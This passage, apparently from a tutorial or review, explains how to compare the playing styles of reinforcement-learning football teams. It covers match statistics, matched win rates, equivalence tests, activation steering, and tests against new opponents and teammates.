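They compared these policies and the bot on 11 measures: goals, shots, shot accuracy, possession, passes, pass accuracy, tackles, interceptions, assists, player movement and team formation. They measured team formation with four statistics: a centroid weighted by distance from the ball, the area of the convex hull, the total distance from players to their nearest opponents, and the team's length-to-width ratio. A radar chart shows each policy's profile.

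Song and colleagues did not match the policies' win rates, and they use the chart partly to show that later training improved general skills. Differences in passing or possession could therefore reflect strength as well as style. The data come from matches among the policies and the bot. No team played itself, so each faced a slightly different set of opponents. The researchers also rescaled the measures for the chart, which can make a small difference on one axis look as large as a big difference on another. An evaluator therefore needs the original values and their margins of error.

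The profiles can help decide what to test. Someone could play all five policies against the same outside opponents, look for pairs with equivalent win rates, and apply the matched comparison to those pairs. Earlier versions of the policies, saved during training, would provide more candidates.

*Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) tested a football policy with adjustable style settings. In each style, the policy played 1,000 episodes against the same opponent model, whose own style varied at random, and the paper compares average match statistics. Differences between styles may include differences in strength, because the setting that encourages goals produced the most goals at its highest value. Even if two styles' true win rates were exactly 50%, an equivalence test with a 5-percentage-point margin would have only about 45% power with 1,000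 episodes per style.

An evaluator can also change one team's behaviour without changing its network weights. *Policy Gradient Steering* adds a fixed vector, computed from a small set of scored examples, to the network's internal activations. Removing the vector restores the original policy. The paper reports that this can change specific team behaviours in football and that the effects carry over to other opponents. An evaluator could use it to make a team pass more, then test whether its win rate stays within 5 percentage points of the original. If it does, the two versions are a matched pair with the same training history.

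### When the difference matters

A difference in style often matters when a team meets new opponents. Chen and colleagues point out that an opponent can exploit a team that always plays the same way. Bettini and colleagues suggest that their diverse team coped better with an unfamiliar opponent because it had met more varied situations in training. A comparison of one pair of teams is not enough to establish that explanation.

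The behavioural comparison can help an evaluator choose new opponents to test. In the worked example, X passes when a defender blocks the run and Y keeps running. An opponent that marks the free teammate should therefore do better against X than against Y, and one that sends a second defender to the runner should do better against Y. If neither prediction holds, the difference in passing is real but may have little effect on results.

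Teams with equal win rates may also differ in how well they play with a new teammate. A passing team relies on players making the right runs, so it may suffer more when one of them is replaced. An evaluator can test this by letting another team's policy control one player and repeating the matches. If X's win rate falls from 50% to 35% and Y's falls from 50% to 46%, Y is the better choice for a mixed team. The evaluator should try several replacements in several positions, since a single newcomer might happen to suit one team.

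Sometimes a team is required to play in a certain way. A researcher may need a team that cooperates, or a game designer may want opponents that pass the ball and don't rely on a fault in the offside rule. The evaluator should test each team against the requirement. If the designer asks for at least 10 passes per 1,000 steps with the ball, X and Y both qualify, despite their different styles. If the players also have to pass when a defender blocks their run, only X qualifies.
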